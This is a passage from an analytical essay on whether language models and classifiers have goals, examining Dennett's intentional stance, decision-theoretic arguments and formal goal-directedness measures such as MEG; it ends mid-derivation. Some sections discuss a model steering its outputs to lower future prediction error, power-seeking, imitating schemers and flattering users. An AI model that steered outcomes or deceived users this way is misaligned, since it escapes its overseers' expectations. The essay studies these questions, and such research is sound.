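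## The argument that goals are whatever best explains behaviour

Butlin's account requires knowing how a system learned before deciding whether it has goals, but many philosophers of mind think this knowledge is unnecessary. People ascribe wants to dogs, toddlers and chess opponents without knowing how they came to behave as they do. According to interpretationism, such ascriptions are true whenever they explain the behaviour well enough. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) formulate it as the claim that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, the system need not be conscious or intelligent, and no particular part of it has to correspond to a particular desire.

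### Dennett's three stances

The best-known version is Dennett's intentional stance. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, compares it with two other methods of prediction that Dennett describes. Someone who takes the physical stance treats the system as a mechanism and applies the laws of physics. This works for anything in principle, but in practice only for fairly simple things. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the system will do what it was designed or evolved to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it.

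The intentional stance, which treats the system as a rational agent, involves more steps. The interpreter has to consider the system's senses, needs and past to decide which beliefs and wants to ascribe to it. A thirsty animal that can see a pool should walk towards it, unless it believes a predator is waiting there.

Dennett adds that we should take the intentional stance only where it gives predictions we could not feasibly get from the physical or design stance, and that we should ascribe no more detailed beliefs and wants than those predictions need. A thermostat cannot tell a room from a fish tank, so we should not credit it with beliefs about rooms. At most, it can believe that something is "too something". A chess computer is a much better candidate for the intentional stance. During a game, nobody can calculate its moves from its circuits, or predict them just from knowing that its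 designers built it to play chess. Its opponent has to consider whether it wants the bishop or thinks its queen should come out early.

In this procedure, an interpreter uses a system's past training only as a clue to what the system wants, just as they might guess that an animal wants water because it has not drunk all day. If the behaviour contradicts the guess, the interpreter drops it. This is why an interpreter treats the frozen DQN and its mimic alike.

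### Desire as a disposition

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave a more exact account in 1984, which Goldstein and Levinstein use to examine language models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). On his account, you desire an outcome if you are disposed to do things that would help bring it about if your beliefs were true. You believe a claim if you are disposed to do things that would help satisfy your desires if the claim and your other beliefs were true.

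The definitions of belief and desire each mention the other, so an interpreter has to ascribe the two together. Suppose a man goes out under dark clouds without an umbrella. Perhaps he wants to stay dry and doesn't expect rain, or he expects rain and likes it. To tell which, we would need to see more of what he does, such as whether he first brings in the washing.

The word "disposed" implies that a desire includes what a system would do in situations that never arise, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A record of good behaviour is therefore not enough to establish a desire. This is a particular difficulty with supervised learners, because their training examples may be consistent with many different dispositions.

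### Calculators, chess programs and text predictors

Dung applies Dennett's view to AI systems through a notion of minimal goal-directedness. A system is minimally goal-directed when it aims for certain states of itself or its surroundings in many kinds of situation and tries to maintain those states when something disturbs them. As on Dennett's view, ascribing the aim only has to be useful. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful substances, but a table does not because it does not move. A pocket calculator does not qualify either, because it does not keep seeking or maintaining any state, and saying that it wants correct answers adds nothing to our predictions.

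A chess program has goals in this sense because we can sometimes understand its play better by supposing that it wants to capture the queen. Dung thinks that complex base models have the goal of predicting text accurately for the same reason. For Dung, these goals consist in objective patterns of behaviour that the intentional stance allows us to notice, so they don't exist only in the mind of an interpreter.

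Dung's case for base models has two premises:

1. If ascribing a goal to a system helps us predict, understand or control it, the system has that goal.
2. Ascribing the goal of accurate text prediction to a complex base model helps us in this way.

Butlin can accept the second premise and still deny the conclusion. Butlin holds that ascribing a goal must also identify the right sort of cause, which is learning that responded to the consequences of the system's outputs. The two philosophers agree about how base models learn and can agree about what they do, but they disagree about the first premise. Measuring how well a base model predicts text could not settle that disagreement.

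The second premise also has problems. A calculator gives the right answer to sums that nobody has ever entered, much as a base model gives sensible probabilities for sentences that nobody has ever written. If this doesn't show that the calculator seeks a state, it is hard to see why it would show that the model does. The model is far more complicated, but complexity alone doesn't make it useful to ascribe a goal to it. Ascribing a goal to a chess program is useful because "it wants the queen" predicts moves that "it plays chess" does not. But for a base model, "it wants to predict text accurately" seems to predict exactly the same behaviour as "its training made it good at predicting text".

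Frankish similarly objects that, to predict a particular response from a desire to predict the next word, an interpreter would also have to ascribe very detailed beliefs about which words follow which in that context. Frankish concludes that this would in effect be a return to the design stance. Dung could reply that ascribing this desire helps people control a base model, since they get better answers by writing a prompt that looks like the start of a document containing a good answer. But someone who thinks only about the model's function would write the same prompt.

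### Whether text is enough, and whether behaviour is steady enough

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether the behaviour of language models is rich and stable enough to need explaining in terms of desires. Here they focus mainly on chatbots, which are trained further after learning to predict text, so their evidence applies only partly to systems trained purely by supervised learning.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a language model has a wide enough range of actions for something like a plan, even if it only produces text. If a person could act only by writing, we would still think they had beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that engineers have already connected language models to robots. Google's PaLM-E can fetch a bag of crisps from a counter when asked.

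There is some evidence that chatbots plan when playing games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that a GPT-3 chatbot tended to offer more as proposer if it had previously played the responder. A GPT-4 chatbot did not change its offers, but as responder it tended to ask for less if it had previously been the proposer. These adjustments are suggestive, but a system trained on many accounts of people playing such games might make them without wanting any money.

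Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They break a task into parts, write and test code, and change their approach when something fails. It is natural to describe such an agent as wanting to meet the user's specification and believing certain things about the code. Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for doubt: the user sets the agent's objectives, the agent forgets everything between sessions, and its apparent goals may be a patchwork of tendencies from different stages of training and different instructions. The first two should matter little to an interpretationist, since a solicitor pursues aims that a client has set, and someone with severe amnesia can still want to eat. The third should matter more, because if no single goal predicts what the agent does, there is little reason to ascribe one.

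Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have desires. Shanahan and colleagues observed in 2023 that a slight change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour considerably. When this happens, it is hard to see the model as using different means to reach the same end.

One could reply that each session produces a different agent. If you ask a model for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent has the goal of beating you and no goal involving poetry. This fits Stalnaker's account, since the dispositions may be stable within each session. But it means that a goal lasts only as long as the conversation, and the reply fails if rephrasing a question in the middle of the game changes how the model plays.

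The same idea could apply to base models, but how well a base model plays chess may depend on the game it is given. When it continues the record of a game, it may play well if the moves so far are strong and badly if they are weak. In that case, assuming that it continues the game as such games usually continue would predict its moves better than assuming that it wants to win. Frankish notes that a network trained to predict moves from human games of every standard might play fairly well but would occasionally make illegal moves, which do not help a player to win.

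Another possible reply is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied behaviour. The model's answers would then vary because it says things it doesn't believe, and instability would be evidence of lying. But an interpreter who can freely adjust the model's beliefs can make almost any output fit a desire to please. The hypothesis therefore needs to make a prediction that could easily be false, for example that the model will endorse a user's mistake even though it answers correctly when nobody has expressed an opinion. It also suits chatbots much better than base models, whose training involves no user. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the matter open and propose testing how far a model's strategies in games stay the same when the prompt changes.

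### The chat game

Frankish also takes an interpretationist approach to chatbots, deliberately choosing the kind of theory most favourable to language models, but ascribes only one basic desire to them. In an informal test, Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the wedding of the novelist Honoré de Balzac. It said that he married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, that he was not in Rome that day, and that his bride was in Berdychiv too. Asked where an admirer named Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author married, it answered Berdychiv. The simplest way to predict these answers is to credit the chatbot with a belief about where Balzac married. In another trial, however, it said he married in Paris.

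Explaining why the chatbot says anything also requires a desire. People usually speak because they want to inform, persuade or comfort someone. Frankish sees no reason to ascribe such wants to a language model, since it has no needs that communication could serve. He instead ascribes to it a desire to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must respond cooperatively by the standards of human conversation, which means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Users can alter the rules for a session by asking for fiction or verse. Frankish describes language models as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but hardly any wants.

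This proposal explains some of the instability without supposing that the model lies. A chatbot that switches from poetry to chess because the user has changed the rules is still playing the chat game. The game's goal is also near-term, since a response can be a good move whatever the reader later does with it.

The argument from needs is less convincing. On the predictive view, a desire to help users would be real if ascribing it improved our predictions, whether or not helping met any need of the system. Frankish argues more convincingly that the extra desire adds no predictive power. This may have been true of a chatbot that only answered questions, but it is less clear for a coding agent. Frankish says that we ascribe richer desires to people because their speech is part of a much larger pattern of behaviour. Interpreters have more such behaviour to explain when an agent edits files,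 runs tests and returns to a failed task.

Frankish and Dung are also describing somewhat different systems. Given a question, a base model may continue with four more, as if completing an exam paper. This would be a poor move in the chat game but might be an excellent prediction of text. If a base model has any goal by interpretation, that goal is more plausibly accurate prediction than conversation.

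### Why fitting the behaviour is not enough

Interpretationism would be empty if a goal only had to be consistent with what a system does. The problem is clearest in decision theory, where a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. Theorems show that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) argues that it doesn't follow that highly capable AI systems will pursue goals, as some people have concluded, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

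The proof is short. Let π(h) be what the system does after a history h of inputs and outputs, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

Any system can be described as maximising a function that gives whatever it does the highest possible score, 1, at every step. AI Impacts gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, which maximises a function that rewards it for doing exactly that. A table likewise maximises a function that rewards standing still. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this argument as technically sound but maintains that consistent preferences and goal-directed behaviour are still importantly connected.

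Dennett's rules of economy exclude such functions. We can write down U only if we already know what the system does in every situation. If we have watched it in a thousand situations, U needs a thousand entries, as many as a plain list of its outputs, and we can't use them to predict what it will do in the next situation. "It wants to win at chess" takes only a few words plus the rules of the game, and we can use it to predict moves in positions nobody has seen. An ascribed goal is informative when it is much shorter than a list of the behaviour it describes, or when it predicts behaviour that wasn't used to choose it. Several researchers have developed numerical measures based on these ideas.

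In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah suggests that a goal-directed system should have some goal that lets us predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. Shah wants "human well-being" to count as such a goal but not "follow this particular policy" or "choose actions that begin with the letter A", and admits to having no general theory of the difference. Requiring goals to have short descriptions would exclude most particular policies, but not the rule about the letter A, which is short and lets us make definite predictions. That rule seems wrong as a goal because it concerns only the action itself, and nothing the action brings about. The same objection applies to the goal of giving an accurate next word.

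Shah also considers whether we ascribe goals mainly to things we don't understand. People once explained rain and wind by the wishes of gods. Similarly, someone who knows that OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, learned by playing against itself can predict that it will handle unfamiliar tactics badly. Saying that it wants to win doesn't help us predict this. Dung's appeal to objective patterns partly answers this concern, since finding a second way to predict a system doesn't remove a pattern that was already there. But goals are still harder to identify in neural networks than in animals. We know roughly what animals want before we watch them, so we can recognise a clumsy attempt to get it. With an unfamiliar network, we often can't tell a failed attempt at one goal from a successful attempt at another.

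### Goals that an output satisfies at once

The essay *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* proposes a utility function for text predictors that is more informative than Shah's construction but does not involve distant outcomes. In ordinary training, each prediction gets its own score immediately. If we describe the trained model as having values, those values concern which output to give in each context. The model satisfies them completely by giving that output, without first having to change anything in the world. A system at the opposite extreme values only a tiny set of final outcomes and will do whatever leads to them.

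A commenter objected that "utility" normally applies to states of the world, not to outputs. The essay's author replied that a system can treat its own behaviour as part of the world and have preferences about it. This justifies the term, but a utility function of this kind gives a system no reason to gather resources or resist being switched off. The author also agreed with another commenter that a predictor without distant goals could still imitate people who have them, for example by simulating a committee of ten clever humans at a thousand times normal speed.

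*Instrumentality makes agents agenty* presents the same idea in terms of means and ends. A predictor that valued correct predictions in the ordinary sense would act to make them more likely, and its author knew of no pure predictor that visibly did so. The essay makes an exception for cases where any of several predictions would come true if the model made it, because training on prediction error does not discourage the model from choosing among them for some other reason.

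### A test: does the system make its own text easy to predict?

Stalnaker's definition suggests a way to distinguish the near goal of predicting the next word accurately from the distant goal of keeping prediction error low over time. When a model writes a passage, its own words become its later inputs, so a model with the distant goal would be disposed to write text that is easy to continue.

Evan Murphy and Megan Kinniment (2022) describe a simple case. Suppose the word "this" occurs 10,000 times in a model's training text. An ordinary English sentence follows it 9,999 times. The other time, it is followed by a strange marker, "~!@", and then the letter "a" over and over. We prompt the model with "this" and see what it writes.

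To see what is at stake, we can score each word by the negative logarithm of its probability, as with the panda photograph. The marker has a probability of 0.0001 and so costs about 9.2. Assume that words in an ordinary sentence cost 3 on average, and that each "a" after the marker costs 0.01. An ordinary passage of 50 words then costs about 150, while the marker followed by 49 letters costs about 9.7. Starting with the marker is much worse for the first word but pays off by the fourth. The possible descriptions of the model lead to these predictions:

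| Description of the model | What it writes after "this" |
|---|---|
| It wants the next word to be accurate | The marker about once in 10,000 samples |
| It wants low prediction error over the whole passage | The marker almost every time |
| It wants to play the chat game | A relevant reply, such as asking what "this" means |
| It wants to please the user | Something the user would like, so hardly ever the marker |
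| It has the function of predicting text and no goal | The marker about once in 10,000 samples |

The unlikely first step is essential. If a passage has already begun to repeat itself, more repetition may be the most probable continuation, so an accurate predictor would produce it without trying to make anything easier.

Looking ahead is not enough either. In a discussion of the proposal, one commenter prompted GPT-3 with a description of a fierce orange animal from India that was kept in a zoo, followed by "The animal in the cage is". The model gave "a" a higher probability than "an", which suggests that it was already anticipating "tiger". Murphy replied that this anticipation helps the model predict the article correctly. Steering would mean making a worse prediction now so that later ones are better.

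Murphy and Kinniment did not run this test on a base model, partly because it would require a thorough search of the training text, but they said they would be surprised if GPT-3 failed it. They ran a related experiment on InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each prompt told a model to choose at random between options A and B, one offensive and the other harmless. Over 1,088 prompts, three of the four fine-tuned models clearly favoured the letter of the harmless option, while the base models showed almost no preference. Most of the fine-tuned models had learned by supervised training on human demonstrations and on model outputs that people had rated highly.

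Murphy and Kinniment realised that a model might avoid a letter simply because it appeared next to offensive words in the prompt, so the experiment could not show whether the models were choosing letters based on the text that would follow. The result had at first looked like steering because the letters themselves are harmless and the models seemed to be avoiding what would come after them.

Imitation can also produce misleading results. A commenter on *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs* noted that we have no good way to separate a model's own behaviour from the behaviour of a character it is simulating. A model that writes as a schemer will seem to care about consequences. This is less of a problem for the test with the strange marker, because human authors rarely try to make their next sentence easy to guess.

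A model might want low prediction error over time and still never steer, because it did not believe that its words affected its later inputs. Stalnaker's definitions allow this combination, since desires lead to action only through beliefs. Under Dennett's rules, we should not ascribe a desire that makes no difference to what the model would do. For safety, though, it matters whether the model would start to steer after learning how its outputs were used. Researchers could therefore run the test both with and without telling the model that it will have to continue its own text.

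The test cannot settle the dispute between Dung and Butlin, because wanting an accurate next word and merely having the function of predicting it lead to the same output. To separate them, researchers would need a situation in which the model could do something to improve a prediction before making it. They might let a base model look up the source of a passage, in a format that no one in its training text uses for that purpose. If the model looked up the source before predicting the next word, the goal of accuracy would explain the lookup, which the function alone did not lead us to expect.

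## Formal definitions and measures of goal-directedness

If a base model looked up the source of a passage before predicting its next word, interpreters would still have to judge whether the goal of accuracy explained the lookup well enough. Several researchers have tried to replace such judgements with exact definitions, most of them inspired by Dennett, that can be used to decide whether any system is goal-directed or to score how goal-directed it is. They usually illustrate their definitions with a mouse moving through a grid. An image classifier is a harder test, because people agree on its function but dispute whether it has a goal.

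### Adapting to different effects

Under the criterion of causal adaptation, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Going right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If someone changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had enough trials to notice will start going left.

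The formal version uses a causal model, which is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each ordinary variable, such as the mouse's position, has a "mechanism" that determines how it depends on its causes. The slipperiness of the ice belongs to the mechanism for position, and the mouse's policy is the mechanism for its choice. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, lets the system adjust, and records whether the policy changes. Two further checks identify what the system is after:

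1. Cut a variable off from everything it affects. If the policy still responds to changes in that variable's mechanism, the system values the variable for its own sake.
2. Cut the system's action off from everything it affects. If the policy then stops responding, it had been responding because of what the action led to.

The cheese passes the first check. The mouse's position fails it, because the mouse would no longer adapt to the ice if its position made no difference to getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents and goals under assumptions including that agents choose optimally and can learn about each change.

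Suppose a zookeeper feeds bamboo to the animals that a classifier labels "panda" and other food to the rest. If the classifier's weights are fixed, nothing the zookeeper does will change its policy, so, like the frozen DQN, it does not count as an agent. If we include the process that created the classifier, as with the thermostat, whether it counts as an agent depends on which effects of its labels we change.

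Changing what the zookeeper does would not affect retraining, as with AlexNet. During training, however, a label also affects the loss. Suppose engineers penalize a missed panda nine times as heavily as a false alarm. Answering "panda" then minimizes the expected loss whenever the probability of a panda is above 0.1 instead of 0.5, so a retrained classifier will accept blurry photographs that it used to reject. If the loss no longer depended on the label, changing these penalties would have no effect on training. The classifier and its training process, taken together, therefore pass both checks, and their goal is a low loss.

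Kenton and colleagues treat a similar predictor as an agent. In an actor-critic system, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates the reward each will bring. They give the critic the utility −(R − Y)², where Y is its estimate for the chosen action and R is the reward that follows, so its only aim is accuracy. Unlike a classifier's labels during training, the critic's estimates influence what happens next, but this influence is not part of its utility.

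If retraining counts as adaptation, a classifier has at most a near goal, and that goal belongs to the classifier and its training together. Kenton and colleagues remark that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. A sceptic could say that a classifier's goal-directedness lies entirely in that process.

Retraining can also make a system adapt to how its outputs influence people. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender that maximises predicted clicks instead of real ones, a design intended to remove any incentive to influence users' opinions. If engineers fit the click predictor to records of past users, though, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the records, then the predictor, and then the recommendations. A classifier could adapt in the same way if people's reactions to its earlier labels shaped its next set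 of training data.

### Comparing a goal-seeker with a device

Orseau and colleagues need only a record of what the system did. An observer compares two hypotheses: that the system is an agent pursuing some goal, and that it is a device reacting to its inputs by some rule. Each hypothesis is a weighted mixture of many particular goals or rules. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

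P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A and D are the probabilities that the agent and device hypotheses assigned to the observed behaviour.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis assumes that the triangle takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The device hypothesis assumes that each move depends only on what is in front of the triangle and on its last move. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of the triangle's moves under each hypothesis, so a lower number means a better fit.

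| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the direct route to the magenta balloon, the difference gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow route to the blue balloon is still evidence for an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident.

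In a more general version, a goal or rule that takes n bits to describe gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. This favours the agent hypothesis for AlphaGo's policy network, but not for a classifier. To predict anything from the goal "give the correct label", we must specify which label is correct for each photograph, and that information makes up most of the description under either hypothesis. If it takes a million bits, and "apply this rule" and "try to agree with this rule" add perhaps ten bits each, the odds stay roughly even. Showing the classifier more photographs won't change the odds, because both hypotheses predict the same labels.

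Go is different because finding a winning move takes a lot of calculation, for which the agent hypothesis is not penalised. Orseau and colleagues recognise that this can make the comparison unfair. If long calculations count against devices but not agents, everything may start to look like an agent, so they suggest penalising goals as well. Labelling a photograph requires no calculation about consequences, so leaving planning unpenalised does not make a classifier look more like an agent.

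Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does. It could therefore mistake their pipe-blocking rock for an agent.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the two competing hypotheses with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a policy π and a utility function U, the definition is

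MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | inputs) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions D, each with |D| options, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. Π_U is a set of model policies containing, for each achievable average utility, the most random policy that achieves it. The measure can therefore detect imperfect agents as well as perfect ones. For a single decision, each model policy chooses option d with probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of d). At β = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more reliably.

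MacDermott and colleagues work through the case of a mouse that sees which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its MEG is 0.19 nats, a nat being the unit of information when logarithms are natural. We can do the same for a classifier with two labels that is right 90% of the time. Let the utility be 1 for the correct label and −1 for the wrong one. The best model policy has β = ln 3, or about 1.1, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. Its average log-probability is

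0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325

A uniform guess gets ln 0.5, or about −0.693, on every photograph. The difference is about 0.37 nats, which is the classifier's MEG for the goal "output the correct label". A perfect classifier gets 0.69, the highest possible score with two labels. Over 100 photographs the score adds up to about 37 nats, which means the classifier's labels are around 10¹⁶ times more probable if we predict them from the goal than if we predict them by tossing a coin.

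This is overwhelming evidence that the classifier is not guessing, which was never in doubt. The mouse and the classifier have the same causal diagram, in which a situation and a choice together determine success, so a classifier that was right 80% of the time would get the same score as the mouse. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never a warm one would get the full 0.69. A classifier with 1000 labels that was right 90% of the time would score about 5.9, because a random guess would hardly ever be right. MEG therefore cannot distinguish performing a function well from having the corresponding goal. It compares the goal's predictions with chance, whereas Dennett's rules of economy would require comparing them with the function's predictions.

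The score also depends on which utility functions we consider. If we allow any utility function over a system's own outputs, Shah's construction gives every deterministic policy the maximum score. The 90% classifier would then score 0.69 for outputting its own labels, mistakes included, which is more than it scores for outputting correct labels. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. They recommend measuring it towards other variables, such as later states of the world.

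This helps only partly. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect, so the classifier scores zero for feeding animals correctly if the zookeeper ignores its labels. But if the zookeeper follows the labels 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the classifier's MEG for "each animal gets the right food" is 0.37, the same as its MEG for labelling the animals correctly. This is because the measure ignores the scale of the utility function, so a larger β can make up for the zookeeper's unreliability.

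If the zookeeper starts doing the reverse of what the labels indicate, most animals will get the wrong food. The classifier will keep giving the same labels, and its score will still be 0.37, because MEG is as high for reliably failing at a goal as for reliably achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, which would give −0.37. A system that wanted the animals to get the right food, and knew about the change, would have switched its labels. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that future work could combine MEG with interventions of the kind Kenton and colleagues use, to separate true goals from ones that merely fit familiar conditions.

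### Training a detector

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) start from the idea that a goal-directed policy should be nearly optimal for many reward functions. In a small artificial world, we can generate a policy either by choosing an action for each state at random, or by choosing a reward function at random and working out the best policy for it. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability that the second method produces it divided by the probability that the first does.

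To estimate this ratio, Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies by the two methods and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, the ratio is p/(1 − p), so a p of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4. They tested this on 10,000 artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The most predictive feature was whether a policy tended to stay in the same state. Policies from reward functions did so less often and kept more states within reach, which other researchers have linked to seeking power.

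Image classifiers get a neutral score by this definition, because a label does not affect which photograph comes next and a random reward function is equally likely to favour any label for any photograph. With two photographs and two labels, there are four possible classifiers, and each has a probability of one quarter under both methods. The ratio is therefore 1, however accurate the classifier is. A policy scores higher for exploiting the way actions lead to later states, which is close to what Butlin considers essential. But the definition applies to the finished policy, so DQN and its mimic would get the same score.

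Xu and Rivera then tried to extend the method to a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They used a related comparison, between policies for ordinary reward functions and policies for "sparse" ones, which reward only a few events and so should require looking further ahead. As a stand-in for this difference, they fine-tuned versions of the model on mathematics problems with a loss that covered every word, ten words per text, or one word per text. They trained a classifier on the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input, and tested it on models fine-tuned on different mathematics problems. The classifier ranked the one-word models as the most sparsely trained, the ten-word models next and the every-word models last. Xu and Rivera report an accuracy of more than 70% for the every-word loss.

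This shows that training leaves detectable traces, but not that the traces are goals. All the versions learned by supervised training with the same kind of loss as in the panda example. If the scored words are random, as Xu and Rivera describe them, scoring one word gives the same average gradient as scoring them all, but with more noise. Their description of the code refers to the last words instead, which would concentrate training on the end of each answer. In either case, the loss does not reward a prediction for what it makes possible later. In the artificial worlds, their classifiers also could not reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary ones, the comparison that the language-model experiment is meant to approximate.

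Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is hard to establish a ground truth for such a detector. They also describe text prediction as a very dense training signal and speculate that densely trained systems could be highly capable without being goal-directed. If so, base models would be among the least goal-directed language models, but Xu and Rivera's experiment does not test this because it includes no reinforcement learning.

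### Whether the measures are objective

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score reflects how well a system fits the model researchers chose for it. They begin with a mouse in a grid without cheese, where every route is equally good, so wandering looks the same as searching. MEG gives the mouse a score of zero, but they point out that zero is also the highest score possible in that grid, so all behaviours tie. In another case, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. They say the way we formalise this situation determines whether the theorem about goals a system cannot affect applies.

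MacDermott and colleagues have a good answer to both cases. If every policy gets the same utility, the only model policy is a random one, so the score is zero however we draw the diagram. They treat MEG as a measure of evidence for a goal, so a score of zero does not mean that there is no goal. A mouse that badly wants cheese can't show it where there is no cheese, but an experimenter can add some to find out.

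How finely to distinguish goals is a more serious problem. A panda classifier might aim to give labels that are true, labels that human annotators would give, or labels that go with black and white fur. These goals lead to the same label for almost every photograph. A photograph of a dog painted to look like a panda would distinguish some of them, but we could always divide the remaining candidates more finely.

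In one experiment that illustrates this difficulty, MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy for a grid in which any of four squares counted as the goal. The policy scored 18.9 when measured against the reward function used to compute it, but about 35 against the best-fitting utility function their program found. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its movements better than the goal it was optimal for. Computing a new policy after moving the walls would show that the other squares counted too, but a policy that repeated its old moves would not.

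Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can avoid these problems by looking inside networks, since different networks may pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, then trained further classifiers to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. These did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, though they allow that their detection method may be partly to blame. The result is weak evidence about goals in any case, because the networks were supervised classifiers, and on Butlin's account they had functions but no goals. The experiment failed to read those functions from raw weights, but activations, which Xu and Rivera used, may be easier to read.

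*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. It argues that we can't establish whether a system meets any of these conditions without first choosing a reference frame. Any behaviour fits some goal, so we need a principle to exclude pointless goals. Whether a fixed policy is adaptive depends on whether any change in output counts as adaptation or only a change in the policy does. For a panda classifier, we must also decide whether its boundary includes the training process.

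Much of this is right, and Kenton and colleagues accept a version of it. In their framework, what counts as a goal depends on which variables the diagram includes. If we leave out the cheese, the mouse's goal becomes its own position.

Frame-dependence does not make the measurements meaningless. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the platform, but it has a definite value in each case. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly defends formal measures because they make the interpretation explicit and specify which candidate goals it is relative to. Once we choose correct labels as the goal and a uniform guess as the baseline, anyone who does the calculation will get 0.37. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves willing to accept such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions.

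Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, which would make some frames better than others. By that standard, a frame that gives the zookeeper's classifier a goal about feeding animals is poor, because it predicts a change in the labels that doesn't happen.

### Measures proposed in 2026

A low behavioural score can mean that a system lacks a goal or that it lacks the ability to achieve it, so some researchers now adjust tests of language models for what the models can do. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine behavioural tests with a search for internal representations. They asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in grids of various sizes. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no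 significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to the look of particular grids. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial.

The granularity problem reappeared when Arghal and colleagues removed the door. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. We cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the model was attracted to keys or thought that the key might be useful. Arghal and colleagues also found a rough map of the grid in the model's activations, including its own position and the goal's, and its moves broadly fitted this map. Comparing a system's behaviour with its picture of its situation can distinguish a system that heads for the wrong place by mistake from one that is pursuing something else.

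Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test, from *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026), rates systems on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. The ratings draw on philosophy and American case law and are meant to help decide how much oversight a system needs. Chiappetta and Mahari leave further validation to later work. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, the rating for purpose depends on whether a goal stays stable when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to divert the system. The lowest rating for purpose is for systems that represent no goal and only react to their inputs. An image classifier would presumably get this rating. AlphaGo's policy network also only reacts to its inputs, but it looks like an agent to Orseau and colleagues.

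## What training on prediction error selects for

These measures all apply to a system that already exists. Another approach is to ask which systems a training procedure tends to produce. For supervised learning, a short calculation gives part of the answer. Training on a fixed set of examples never favours an output because of what the output causes. People disagree about what this implies, because a procedure that doesn't favour steering the world might still produce a system that steers it.

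### The gradient with and without effects

Let p(z) be the share of training examples that are of kind z, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss that a network with weights θ gets on such an example. The average loss is the sum of p(z) ℓ(z; θ) over all kinds of example. If the examples are fixed, changing the weights changes only ℓ, so the gradient is

Σ p(z) ∇ℓ(z; θ)

Every part of this sum compares an output with an answer that already exists, as in the panda example.

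Now suppose that people act on the outputs, so that the weights influence which examples turn up. The shares become p_θ(z), and the product rule adds a second sum:

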